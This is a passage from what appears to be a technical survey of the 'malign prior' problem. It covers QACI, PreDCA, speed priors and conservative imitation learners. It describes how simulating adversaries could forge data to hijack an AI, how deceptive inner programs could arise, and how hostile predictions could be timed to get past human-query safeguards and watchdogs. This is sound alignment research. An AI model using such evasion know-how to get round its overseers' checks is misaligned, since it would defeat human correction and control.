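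How much this helps depends on the penalty for running time. If the penalty is proportional to running time, a decoder that runs a trillion times longer to compute the hash has its weight divided by a trillion, about the same reduction as from 40 extra bits of program length. The designers can't make the hash arbitrarily slow, because the person has to be able to sign an answer within the week. To keep the AI from computing it, they suggest a hash that needs a quantum computer while the AI has only ordinary ones. But a civilisation in another universe can build any computer its physics allows, and if it knows the question, it can sign a forged answer just as the person would.

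Sharing location information is more useful. The programs that find the question and the answer can share information, such as how to read the memory of one particular laptop, and count its length only once. Say it takes 200 bits to describe the laptop's memory and 40 bits to specify each date and position within it. A later AI's grooves take 120 bits to describe and 20 bits for each position. Without sharing, the real answer needs 240 bits and the forged one 140, so the forged one gets more weight. With sharing, the description of the laptop is already available from the question, so the real answer needs only 40 bits, while the forged one still needs 140.

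So sharing protects well when the question is real and only the answer is forged. An adversary that forges both can use its own format for both and get the same benefit from sharing.

The two observations are large collections of data that help to identify our world. Leake and Persson would include Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, the AI's code, a copy of a language model and a full explanation of QACI. People would produce one collection before the blob and the other between the blob and the AI's launch. The definition accepts a question only if it finds the blob and both observations in the right order.

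This eliminates worlds that contain the blob by chance but don't otherwise resemble ours. If an adversary has the data and copies them in the right order, it may increase the adversary's advantage. With the invented lengths above, the question alone takes 240 bits to find on the laptop and 140 in the adversary's grooves, a difference of 100. Two observations in the same formats add 80 bits for us and 40 for the adversary, which increases the difference to 140. More identifying data help against this adversary only if it finds them harder to copy, or harder to display in an easy-to-find place, than we do.

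Leake rejects letting the location programs use information from the observations, because the programs could then return the observations as constants without finding them in any world.

The last defence deals with forgeries that get through. Instead of averaging the scoring functions, the AI could combine them with Rose, a bargaining rule by Alexander Appel that is meant to resist threats. Rose changes how the scoring functions share influence but doesn't make forgeries harder to find. Leake also hopes that the people in the hypothetical weeks will find a decision theory that lets them stop worrying about adversaries. A commenter under *an argument against indirect normativity* wrote that blackmail could let a remote attacker take over an AI unless its designers had prepared for it, and that nobody yet knew how to describe the kind of equilibrium needed. Even if the people in those weeks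 found one, a forger's answers would stay the same.

Leake and Persson also considered asking for scores for whole worlds instead of actions. An AI might then give less importance to hijacked simulations, because it can't steer much of the future in them. They weren't sure how to arrange this, or whether it would help.

### Guessing the file

Leake has a more basic doubt about the blob, and asks people who know more physics for help. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. An alien superintelligence could therefore generate a random string of the right length and treat it as somebody's blob. In one branch, the string would match the file on the designers' computer exactly, even though the alien has never observed or simulated the Earth.

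Making the file longer doesn't protect it from this kind of forgery if the designers used a quantum random number generator. If the blob has N bits, the lucky branch has only 2^-N of the alien's weight, and N is in the billions. But the designers' own file also appears in only 2^-N of the branches that lead from the moment they pressed the button. Both weights shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on N.

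The observations are harder to guess. The text of Wikipedia is far more probable given the Earth's history than as the output of a random generator, so an alien guessing blindly is much less likely to produce it than our world is. The alien could avoid most of this disadvantage by simulating the Earth's history and letting the simulation branch as the real world does, but it would also have to make the copy take fewer bits to describe than the original.

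Designers could generate the blob from a short seed with an ordinary program. The file would then have a much higher probability in our world, but a decoder could compute it from the seed even if memory were empty. So the randomness that prevents decoders from cheating also makes guessing feasible.

Another open problem Leake lists, this one without aliens, is that somebody might launch a hostile AI during one of the hypothetical weeks, and the AI could then write the answer. The person answering can't rule this out, because the weeks take place in the ordinary world.

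### Looking for whoever made the AI

Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) searches each hypothetical universe for agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. Leake took some of the ideas behind QACI from PreDCA, but wanted to be surer of selecting the human user rather than something else, such as a nearby fly or evolution.

The protocol needs hypotheses that describe a universe from the outside, with the AI in it. A cartesian agent describes everything from its own point of view, so it needs bridge rules to translate the state of the physical world into what its camera sees. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over the camera. The agent can suppose, with little added complexity, that the constants of physics change whenever every pixel goes black,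 because that event is very simple from its point of view. A physicist would find the idea absurd. The same bias helps an adversary that behaves normally until a certain observation and then interferes.

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* does not use bridge rules. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected value over the set. A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the world and the outputs of programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform is applied to this belief to determine which programs the universe runs.

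Roughly, a universe runs a program if something physical in that universe would have been different had the program's output been different. For example, if 17 × 23 weren't 391, a calculator working it out would display another number, so the calculator's universe runs that computation. The AI knows its own source code and looks for places where a hypothetical universe runs it. The AI expects to observe the inputs the code receives there.

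Bridge rules could also return through the AI's values. Suppose each hypothesis came with its own translation from physics into the things the AI cares about, such as paperclips. An adversary could then arrange its universe so that a very simple translation would yield a picture of our world. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching value to computations rather than physical objects.

An adversary therefore gains little by putting its copy somewhere easy to describe, because no hypothesis has to describe the location. But it keeps any advantage it gets from simpler physics. In the invented comparison, our physics takes 400 bits to describe and the adversary's takes 300. Removing every pointer and output channel still leaves the adversary 100 bits ahead, before any penalty for its effort or its choice of targets. PreDCA has to deal with that advantage in other ways.

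### Catching the simulator

An agent counts as a precursor of the AI if it could have followed some policy under which the AI's code would never have run. The engineers who built the AI are precursors. In a universe where adversaries simulate the AI, they are precursors too, because they could have chosen not to run the simulation.

People the AI creates or alters aren't on the list, because their existence depends on the AI's behaviour. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing people to have convenient values.

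The definition has a technical flaw. If a hypothesis makes it certain that an agent creates the AI, then assuming that the agent does something else contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests testing slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that do not make the AI's creation certain.

A classifier then sorts the precursors, using evidence that can include each one's intelligence, its computing power, and a rough model of human neuroscience. If any precursor is clearly something other than a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the protocol discards the entire hypothesis as a probable simulation. In the remaining hypotheses, the AI works out what the human precursors want and combines their utility functions. It could also choose a policy by a vote in which each hypothesis counts in proportion to its prior weight.

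The classifier may have to be extremely accurate. If the adversary had the 133-bit lead from the earlier invented example and the margin were 0.1, the classifier would have to remove all but one part in 10^41 of the hostile weight. If the two sides started with equal weight, removing a little over 90% would be enough. Adversaries would also have a reason to look as human as possible. Kosoy asks only that most malign hypotheses, by weight, contain a precursor that the classifier recognises. She had no concrete plan for building the classifier, which would need knowledge from outside computer science.

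Mistakes could be permanent. Kosoy notes that once the AI is confident about who its precursors are, it will defer to its users only as far as the inferred utility function requires.

Kosoy has proposed a further test to pick out the user from everyone else who ever affected the AI's existence. It relies on the fact that an agent close to the AI can respond to it quickly. The test measures how much information about the AI's actions would reach the agent's observations if those actions were random, then does the same in the other direction. The user sees every symbol on the screen almost at once, whereas a distant stranger learns about the AI's actions much later, if at all. The AI can't detect every nerve signal in the user's brain, so Kosoy suggests setting a time limit that only the user should meet and choosing the agent with the strongest connection within it.

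A critic objected that simulators could change the details of their simulation so that they met the limit and the user didn't. Kosoy replied that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, or the AI's data will rule it out. That includes the AI and the user responding to each other, so the simulators can't weaken the connection between them. The critic pointed out that the AI doesn't know every microscopic detail of the user's brain, so simulators could alter some of these details and delay the signals slightly. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would still leave the user within the limit. If real users respond within a tenth of a second and the limit is one second, a delay of a few microseconds makes no difference.

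Kosoy's reply gives good reason to think that the user will stay on the list of candidates, but it doesn't keep the simulators off, since they may be able to read the AI's output as soon as it appears. She accepts that a cleverly arranged simulation might make a hostile agent look like the user, so she thinks the protocol probably still needs the classifier.

She also conjectures that the protocol might work without any filter. Suppose the AI and the user share a universe, can each see what the other sees, have no special place in the physics, and start from similar priors. Their beliefs should then converge, as in Robert Aumann's theorem about rational agents who know each other's opinions. If the AI came to believe in a simulation, the user would have reason to believe in the same one. That simulation would contain the user in the same relationship with the AI, so the AI would still take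 its values from the right person. But the theorem might also require similar utility functions, which would make the argument circular, because the AI is supposed to get its utility function from the user.

Kosoy was more concerned about an attack in which the simulation contains only a rough imitation of the user, good enough to produce the right keystrokes but too crude for the protocol to recognise as an agent. The user would then be missing from the list of candidates, whatever the time limit. She suggested that the protocol might have to accept roughly simulated agents as users, or that any imitation accurate enough to fool the AI might itself be an agent with similar goals. She hopes to turn these informal arguments into a theorem, much as cryptographers can prove under stated assumptions that a protocol resists every possible attack.

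## What does it cost to change the weighting?

An adversary with simpler physics than ours has an advantage in any scheme that gives an L-bit program a weight of 2^-L, however carefully the designers identify the person. The designers could change the weighting to remove this advantage, but the new weighting would also apply to the program that contains the intended observer. The change therefore helps only if it reduces the adversary's weight by a larger factor.

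In the invented comparison, the program that contains the real typist takes 650 bits and the adversary's takes 517. A change to the weighting therefore has to add over 133 more bits to the adversary's total than to the intended observer's, and 3.3 bits more than that if the observers' margin is 0.1.

### Charging for running time

The universal prior ignores running time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity, Kt, that charges for time as well as length. A program of L bits that takes t steps to print the data costs L + log2(t) bits, so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn this cost into a weight:

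2^-(L + log2(t)) = 2^-L / t

A prior that penalises slow programs in this way is called a speed prior. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he starts from the postulate that the total probability of all data that take more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

Schmidhuber defines his prior with a procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits and gives an L-bit program 2^(i − L) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. An L-bit program that needs t steps therefore first finishes in about phase L + log2(t). Phase i has weight 2^-i, and each program that finishes in it is weighted by a further 2^-L. Filan and colleagues show that a program's total weight is 2^-2L / t, up to a constant factor. Because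 length appears twice in the exponent, the adversary's lead doubles to 266 bits.

Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable, though very slowly. They also predict well. If an algorithm can compute a sequence in polynomial time (a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the sequence's length), the number of prediction errors grows at most with the logarithm of that length.

Suppose that simulating our universe up to the end of the month's typing takes 10^120 steps. This adds log2(10^120), or about 399 bits, to the intended program's total, which rises from 650 to 1,049 bits. The adversary's program has to run its own universe until agents evolve, then keep running while they simulate the Earth. Its 133-bit lead would disappear only if it ran 10^40 times as long as the intended program.

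A speed penalty could favor either the intended observer or the adversary, depending on how the agents simulate our universe. Suppose the adversary's program needs 10^50 steps to simulate one step of the agents' computer. If the agents simulate our universe in full, the total is 10^170 steps and the intended observer wins by 33 bits. If they find shortcuts and simulate only the Earth, in 10^60 steps of their own computer, the total is 10^110 steps. The adversary is then 166 bits ahead, and the speed penalty has increased its lead.

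The intended program could also skip the distant stars, but it would have to contain the instructions for doing so. A shortcut can save it at most 399 bits, the whole penalty, and storing the state of the Earth on some date would take vastly more. The agents work out their own shortcuts, which adds nothing to the length of their program.

A longer record doesn't help much. Filan and colleagues prove that a program contributes almost nothing in the long run if its running time grows faster than a rival's. But a hostile program that is always a trillion times slower than the intended one loses only 40 bits, however long the record gets.

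The designers also have to decide when to stop counting steps. If t includes the time the person spends reflecting, then careful thought reduces the weight. Someone with an unlimited computer, as in Christiano's scheme, might use 10^1000 steps before answering, which would reduce the weight by about 3,300 bits. A forger avoids this penalty by returning its scores immediately. Counting only the steps up to the end of the record removes the penalty for reflection.

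### How steeply should weight fall with time?

A designer who wants a harsher penalty could make the weight fall exponentially with time. The next table shows several rules applied to the same example.

| Weight | Cost of the intended program | Extra running time that would cancel the adversary's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-L | 650 bits | No amount |
| 2^-L / t | 1,049 bits | 10^40 times as long |
| 2^-2L / t (Schmidhuber) | 1,699 bits | 10^80 times as long |
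| 2^-2L / (t + 1)^2 (an option in QACI) | 2,097 bits | 10^40 times as long |
| 2^-L × 2^-t | About 10^120 bits | 133 steps longer |

Under the exponential rule, an adversary that runs for just 134 steps longer than the intended program loses to it, but the rule also effectively excludes every program that simulates a person. A program that stores a million-bit record word for word might print it in a few million steps, for a total penalty of a few million bits, which is far smaller than the simulations' penalty of about 10^120. The programs that remain contain nobody whose judgement the scheme could use. Under 2^-L / t, the program that stores the record still has a penalty of a million bits, and the simulations easily outweigh it.

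Some neural networks have a similar penalty built in. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor mentions Christiano's view that a network is probably benign if it never uses the same parameters in two places. Each step of computation in such a network needs its own parameters, so the description grows with the amount of computation. A large convolutional network reuses its parameters and can run the Game of Life, and Taylor thinks it has the same weakness as the universal prior.

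Leake rejects the exponential rule on philosophical grounds. QACI gives weight to moments as well as programs. Leake imagines one program that runs every possible computation a little at a time, and gives each of its steps a share of existence. The shares have to add up to a finite total. This excludes 1/n, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit, but it allows either 2^-n or the rule that Leake and Persson adopt, which is proportional to

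1 / (n + 1)^2

Leake prefers the second for a reason from complexity theory. A polynomial amount of computation counts as really doing something, whereas an exponential amount is like getting a result by magic. An exponentially small share should therefore mean that something hardly exists, and a universe shouldn't get so small a share just because it has been running for a while.

This is a fair argument against the exponential, but it doesn't favour the square over the cube. Leake admits this, writing that "at some point you just have to pick something". The choice matters because each increase of one in the power of t adds another 399 bits to the intended program's penalty and gives a larger advantage to whichever side runs faster.

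The quadratic rule also has little effect on forgeries in our own universe if the search starts at the beginning of time. In a universe 13.8 billion years old, a copy made a century from now loses about one part in 70 million of its weight, whereas an exponential rule would eliminate the copy.

Running time also depends on the kind of computer. The obvious way to simulate a quantum system on an ordinary machine takes a number of steps that doubles with each added two-state particle, so each one halves the program's weight under 2^-L / t. For a whole universe, this penalty is as severe as the exponential rule's. Leake therefore wants the program that runs everything to be a quantum one. On an ordinary machine, adversaries in the Game of Life would avoid this penalty for their own physics, and they might predict the typing well enough with an approximation of the typist's brain that takes little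 computation.

### Do hostile programs have to be slow?

Taylor considers people who want to know what someone in a sealed room will say after a year of thought. They give a predictor some data and use it to predict the answer. The predictor shouldn't have to model aliens to do this, and a speed prior seems to discourage hypotheses that include them, because those hypotheses have to simulate much more of the world.

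Taylor doubts that this works, because a hypothesis can estimate how likely the Earth is to be one of the aliens' replicas without simulating the aliens. It could use general reasoning instead, perhaps with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Such a program could be both short and fast.

A commenter asked how such a program would know what the aliens wanted it to print without simulating them, and why an Earth that aliens control would ever outweigh one that nobody controls. The commenter suggested that there may be many possible replicas, each with about the weight of the original. The first question seems hard to answer if the aliens' message is long, but a rough idea of what they want could be enough for a choice between two actions.

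The hostile goals could also come from the program's own search for a solution. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes an argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that fast programs may contain slower ones. For example, a quick way to classify pictures might be to search for a neural network that does the job and then run it. Searching for a faster network could take more time than it saved. The best program overall may therefore run a slow network, which could use its spare computing time to pursue its own aims.

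*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* gives a reason to doubt that a sharp speed penalty would "squeeze out" deception, even though a deceptive system has to keep track of its designers' goal as well as its own. The reason is that for large models and varied tasks, both simplicity and speed favour systems that learn how to learn. Such a system need not be hostile, but a speed penalty doesn't exclude it.

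### Dropping unlikely programs

Designers could also set a limit of N bits:

weight = 2^-L if L ≤ N, otherwise 0

Fixing the program length removes the long tail of programs whose total weight nobody can bound closely. Adding a time limit makes the whole sum computable. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) defines a speed prior with a fixed length and a polynomial time limit. The paper offers no guarantee that this prior approaches the full speed prior, and no finite time limit could provide one.

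A limit on program length doesn't exclude short hostile programs. A limit of 600 bits would remove the real typist but keep the adversary. To keep the intended program, the designers would have to set the limit above that program's length, which nobody knows. Hutter's rough figure for physics alone was 16,000 bits, and a limit that high would still admit an adversary of 517 bits.

A limit on program length may exclude many long hostile programs but keep a shorter one with the same output. By the theorem that Barmpalias explains, if 2^100 programs of 750 bits have the same output, a single program of roughly 650 bits also produces it. A limit of 700 bits would exclude the longer programs but could leave the shorter one, with about as much weight as all of them had together.

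A limit on program length may remove the intended observer, the typist. If our physics involves chance, a program might have to specify the outcome of each chance event. With a million such events that don't affect the typing, the typist's weight could be spread over 2^1,000,000 programs of about 1,000,650 bits each. Their combined weight is 2^-650, but a limit of 10,000 bits removes them all. Some shorter program would still print the same record, but it might not do so by simulating a person whom the scheme could question. An adversary in a universe without chance events would lose no weight this way. Letting programs return probabilities instead of definite bits would reduce this problem.

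A threshold can also be relative, for example keeping only programs within 10 bits of the shortest one that fits the data. This helps if the intended program is already shorter than the adversary's. In the version of the example where the adversary needs 667 bits, the threshold removes it, and the intended observers win even when their margin is tiny. In the original version, the adversary has the shortest program, so the threshold removes the typist instead.

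### Giving away shared knowledge

Some of the adversary's advantage comes from things the designers already know, such as a good deal of physics and the fact that they are about to make an important decision. They could let every program read this knowledge, K, without paying for it. The weight becomes

2^-L(p | K)

where L(p | K) is the length that program p needs when K is free. Adding K to the data wouldn't have this effect. Every program would then have to print K, and adversaries could copy it along with the typing.

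If the designers supply our physics, the intended program shrinks from 650 bits to 250, the length of its pointer. Adversaries in universes with other laws still need 517 bits, so the intended program goes from 133 bits longer than theirs to 267 bits shorter. Adversaries in our own universe also save 400 bits, so the gap between their programs and the intended one doesn't change.

But physicists don't have a complete theory to supply, and a wrong one could make matters worse. Suppose the designers' theory is nearly right but describes a slightly different universe, which also has inhabitants. The typist's program now needs perhaps 150 bits to correct the theory, for a total of 400. If the adversaries live in the universe that the theory describes, their program needs no bits for physics. It needs bits only for their channel, their effort and the choice of our record, which came to 217 in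 the example, so the adversary's lead grows from 133 bits to 183.

A commenter under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests also letting hypotheses refer to the AI's own source code using almost no bits. A hypothesis could then locate the AI by searching for where this code runs, which might shorten the pointer from 250 bits to 40. Agents who only write messages to an output channel gain nothing from this. But agents who simulate the AI are running the same code, so the same short pointer finds their copy. If they live in our universe, their copy then takes about as many bits to specify as the original.

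The most valuable knowledge to build into the weighting is that an important decision depends on the record. Adversaries already make this anthropic update, and Taylor suggests that a predictor which treats itself as part of the world might make it too. In the example, the update would shorten the intended program to the 60 bits needed to pick our record from the important ones, 457 fewer than the adversary needs. The result is Cohen's program that selects important records directly, with the designers supplying the instruction to do so.

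They would have to define "important decision" without mistakes, and the search would also find simulated typists making what look like important decisions. If it found 999 simulated typists for every real one and weighted them all equally, the real typist would have 0.1% of the total weight. Supplying the update defeats adversaries who only broadcast a record, but it gives an advantage to those who build a convincing decision-maker.

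### Choosing the machine at the last moment

Part of the anthropic update comes from concentrating on people whose reference machine makes the adversary's universe simple. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes preventing this by using very precise historical data to determine the machine. Adversaries would have to simulate that history to learn which version of the prior they were trying to influence. If none of them could predict it, none would have a special advantage, and they might all leave the decision alone.

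Based on Xu's guesses about how many universes use a suitable machine, this defence would save 20 to 30 bits. It assumes that precise histories are hard to simulate in every universe and that adversaries can't coordinate. But anyone able to forge a month of typing has already simulated the Earth in great detail, and could probably read the historical data from the same simulation. The designers would also lose control of the machine, and an unlucky choice could make the intended program more than 30 bits longer.

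### Excluding simulations outright

Kosoy's "atheist prior" would give simulation hypotheses no weight at all:

weight = 2^-L if p is not a simulation hypothesis, otherwise 0

If the designers could build it, the size of the adversary's lead would no longer matter.

The prior doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. A filter that catches 99.9% of the hostile weight reduces that weight by about 10 bits. Wrongly rejecting half of the intended observer's weight reduces it by only 1 bit, and rejecting 99% reduces it by 6.6 bits, so it makes sense to reject doubtful programs as long as some intended ones survive. But if the hostile programs lead by 133 bits, the filter would have to be about as accurate as PreDCA's classifier.

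It is hard to see how anyone could write such a filter. Programs aren't labelled. Our own universe contains simulations, from climate models to computer games, and may one day contain simulated people. The filter therefore can't reject every universe that contains one, and has to determine whether the pointer leads to a simulation. It would also have to detect Taylor's replica Earths, which are real planets, and fast hypotheses that reason about simulators without simulating anything.

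To know what to look for, the designers would need metacosmology, Kosoy's study of likely simulators. Even the Holy One in Kosoy's review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* can't predict any one simulator's universe in detail and can only estimate statistics across all of them. People are nowhere near making such estimates. The designers could leave the study to an AI, but it would have to rely on an unfiltered prior until it finished, and the adversaries would have the most to gain from misleading it during that time.

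The filter would also fail if our world were a simulation. It would then remove the real typist, and the designers would have no way to notice.

| Change | Gain | Cost | When it backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide weight by running time | Slow adversaries lose bits, and the prior becomes computable | About 399 bits for the intended program, at 10^120 steps | The agents find shortcuts that make their program faster than the intended one |
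| Let weight fall with the square of time | A stronger penalty that still keeps people in the sum | About 797 bits | The same case, with twice the effect |
| Let weight fall exponentially with time | Evolved adversaries disappear | The intended observer disappears too | The scheme needs a person to consult |
| Drop programs beyond a set length | Removes a tail that nobody can measure | Any intended programs over the limit | The real world takes longer to describe than the adversary's |
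| Supply our physics free | 400 bits against adversaries under other laws | The designers need the right theory | The theory is wrong and describes the adversary's universe |
| Supply the anthropic update free | Up to 590 bits | A formal definition of an important decision | Adversaries simulate people making such decisions |
| Let history choose the reference machine | Perhaps 20 to 30 bits | A machine that may suit the intended program badly | Adversaries have already simulated that history |
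| Exclude simulation hypotheses | About 3.3 bits for each tenfold cut in hostile weight | A definition of simulation, and a science of likely simulators | Our own world is a simulation |

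## Can a scheme be safe if the intended observer holds only a small share?

None of these changes to the weighting guarantees that the real typist will hold most of the weight. An AI that can ask people questions may not need that guarantee. If it checks with a person whenever a credible hypothesis predicts that an action would be a disaster, the correct hypothesis only has to be credible enough to trigger the check. This requires much less weight than the dominance condition, but the AI could have to ask an enormous number of questions.

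### Learning from mistakes

Suppose the AI predicts a series of yes-or-no answers from the typist, always choosing the answer whose programs have more total weight, and sees the true answer after each prediction. Whenever the AI is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong too, and it discards them. In the invented comparison, the remaining weight starts at about 2^-517, nearly all of it the adversary's. It can't fall below 2^-650, the weight of the typist's own program, because that program is always right and is never discarded. So the AI can make at most 133 mistakes, however the adversaries divide their weight among programs.

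In a comment on Arbital, Christiano calls this kind of situation the weak regime. The AI makes a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, people correct them, and the total damage has a limit. In the strong regime, the errors continue, which can happen when an AI counts every copy of itself equally.

Even in the weak regime, a single error can be unacceptable, because a hostile program can save its false prediction for an irreversible decision. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* expects attackers to do this, so a long period of passive observation wouldn't expose them. Christiano adds that the same error can occur in every prediction system at once and persist until a person intervenes.

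*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One untried action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. The learner can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo that choice. The paper's solution is to let the learner ask a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has seen. If similar situations call for similar actions, the learner's average loss compared with the mentor and its rate of questions both tend to zero.

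This learner can be slow to improve. If situations differ along n dimensions, the bound on its total loss grows with time T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions and a million steps, the bound is about half a million, before any constant factors. The learner compares situations rather than forming hypotheses about whole universes, so the malign prior argument doesn't apply to it directly.

### A watchdog with a low threshold

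Christiano's imitator, A, sends a random 1% of its tasks to a human, so a single false prediction would get past this check 99 times in 100. In his article on Arbital, he considers sharing corrections among many systems. If a million of them faced the same decision at once, about 10,000 would receive human feedback, and the rest could learn from it before acting, provided dangerous actions took long enough. He still felt that a world organised like this would be "unreasonably precarious".

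Christiano thought a watchdog was a more general solution. This second system examines each proposed action and alerts the user if it estimates more than a one-in-a-million chance that the user would judge the action a critical failure. The watchdog may also assign almost all its probability to being in a simulation. But if the intended program has a share w of the weight and predicts with certainty that the user would object, the watchdog's estimate of the risk is at least w. It will therefore alert the user as long as w is above one in a million, or roughly 2^-20. Christiano compares the evidence this requires to 20 coin flips.

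The intended program can therefore be almost 20 bits behind, whereas under the dominance condition, with a margin of 0.1, it would have to be 3.3 bits ahead. That is a big improvement, but it doesn't help a typist who is 133 bits behind. Protecting this typist would require a watchdog threshold of about 10^-40, at which some program would probably predict disaster from almost any action. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* accordingly divides the work into two steps, first bringing the correct hypothesis's weight into the same range as those of the hostile ones, then acting cautiously while both remain.

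Christiano wasn't sure how much computing power constant monitoring by the watchdog would need, or whether anyone could make a watchdog conservative enough. He guessed that people could mostly solve these problems.

### Acting only where the models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a similar idea as an algorithm and prove theorems about it. An imitator learns to act like a human demonstrator. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, which can depend on program length as in the universal prior. At every step it does the following:

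1. It ranks the models by their current weight, and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models assigns.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose two models remain. One gives action *a* probability 0.9 and action *b* 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it, so it takes *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with 0.1, and asks the typist with the remaining 0.3. If the typist's program is certain of *a* and the adversary's is certain of *b*, both minimums are zero and the imitator always asks. The real typist answers *a*, and the adversary's program loses all its weight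 without having influenced which action was taken.

If the imitator keeps the correct model, the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's own probability of taking it. The imitator will therefore never choose by itself an action the demonstrator would never take, no matter how much weight the hostile models have.

The correct model has to stay on the short list for this to work. If its prior weight is w, it stays there forever with a probability of at least

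1 − α/w

because data from the demonstrator rarely push the correct model's weight far below its starting value. To be 99.9% sure, the designers need α to be at most a thousandth of w.

The theorem assumes that the correct model is on the original list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The designers also have to estimate w to choose α, and the paper offers no general method for doing so. The results are weaker for events that the demonstrator has only a tiny probability of causing. As that probability falls, the bound on the imitator's probability of causing the event shrinks extremely slowly. Eventually, squaring the demonstrator's probability reduces the bound only about eightfold.

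### How many questions would it take?

If the imitator can choose among A actions, and we add up the cubes of its probabilities of asking over all time, the expected total is at most

A × (1/α)^3 × (24/w + 12)

Questions may never stop completely, but they have to become rarer. Making α ten times smaller makes the bound a thousand times larger. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w.

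The designers can increase w by observing the demonstrator for a while first and treating the resulting weights as the prior. In the invented comparison, the typist has a weight of about 2^-133 after the month of typing. With α a thousandth of that and two possible actions, the bound is about 10^171. Even if the typist started with half the total weight, the bound would be about a trillion.

The actual number of questions can be far lower than the theorem's bound. In a toy simulation, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million models and uses an α of 10^-14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. The theorem's bound for this case is about 10^50 if all the models start with equal weight. However, none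 of the models in the simulation were deceptive.

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the paper, Christiano described a much harder case. There are N models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all the bad models make the same catastrophic prediction, and only the correct model predicts something else. On each of the other decisions, a different bad model is the only one to differ from the rest, and it predicts that the right action would be catastrophic. The AI can't tell these decisions apart, because in each of them one model differs from all the others, so it has to ask N times.

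If the models start with equal weight, N is 1/w, and Christiano thought w was probably below 2^-(10^14). Michael Cohen replied that most wrong models would fail on almost any real data and disappear quickly. The remaining models would be the ones that could imitate the demonstrator, so the number of questions would depend on the ratio of hostile weight to correct weight.

Kosoy proposed a rule that makes this dependence explicit for yes-or-no predictions. Let ε be the most weight that all hostile programs together could have, and δ the least weight that the correct program could have. The AI first discards every program with a weight below δ. It then gives an answer only if the programs that predict it outweigh the others by more than ε, or if no surviving program disagrees. When the lead is more than ε, the harmless programs would have given the same answer by themselves. The number of questions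 is roughly

log2(1/ε) + ε/δ

At first, each question eliminates about half of the weight. Once the remaining weight is down to about ε, a question may eliminate only one program, and at most about ε/δ programs can remain. In the invented comparison, ε/δ is 2^133. Christiano thought it quite possible that the real ratio is 2^100 or more.

But one question is enough to eliminate a hostile program, however much weight it has. The adversaries would need about 2^133 programs to use up 2^133 questions, each departing from the record at a different moment. Christiano pointed out that filler bits could turn a lead of 100 bits into about 2^100 hostile programs. Cohen doubted that these programs would spread out their attacks, because one that attacks early and fails only helps the others exhaust people's patience. Evan Hubinger suggested that they might coordinate, and another commenter thought some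 might have similar goals.

Christiano also argued that if people will answer a billion questions and there are a billion competent hostile programs, people should expect at least as much harm as an attack at the billionth-best opportunity would cause. The number of questions required therefore depends on how many different moments the adversaries would choose to attack, and the total hostile weight sets only an upper limit on that number. Asking could itself be dangerous if every well-designed AI stopped at the same time to wait for an answer.

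### Planning for the worst credible case

The imitator grew out of an earlier design in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). That agent receives rewards and can defer to a mentor. It considers enough of the most likely world models to cover, for example, 95% of the weight, and follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

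According to the main theorem, the probability that the agent will ever cause an event that has never happened before goes to zero as the agent takes more of the weight into account. The designers don't have to describe the event, but a program must be able to check for it with limited computing power.

To prove this, Cohen and Hutter take the correct model of the world and change it so that all reward stops forever if the event occurs. Until then, the altered model makes the same predictions as the correct one, so their relative weights don't change. Any plan that causes the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero. Leike and Hutter used nearly the same construction to trap an agent in a foolish policy. Here the mentor keeps the agent from getting trapped, and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin and heads gives twice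 the reward of tails, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But the design isn't practical to compute, and its performance guarantees hold only in the limit.

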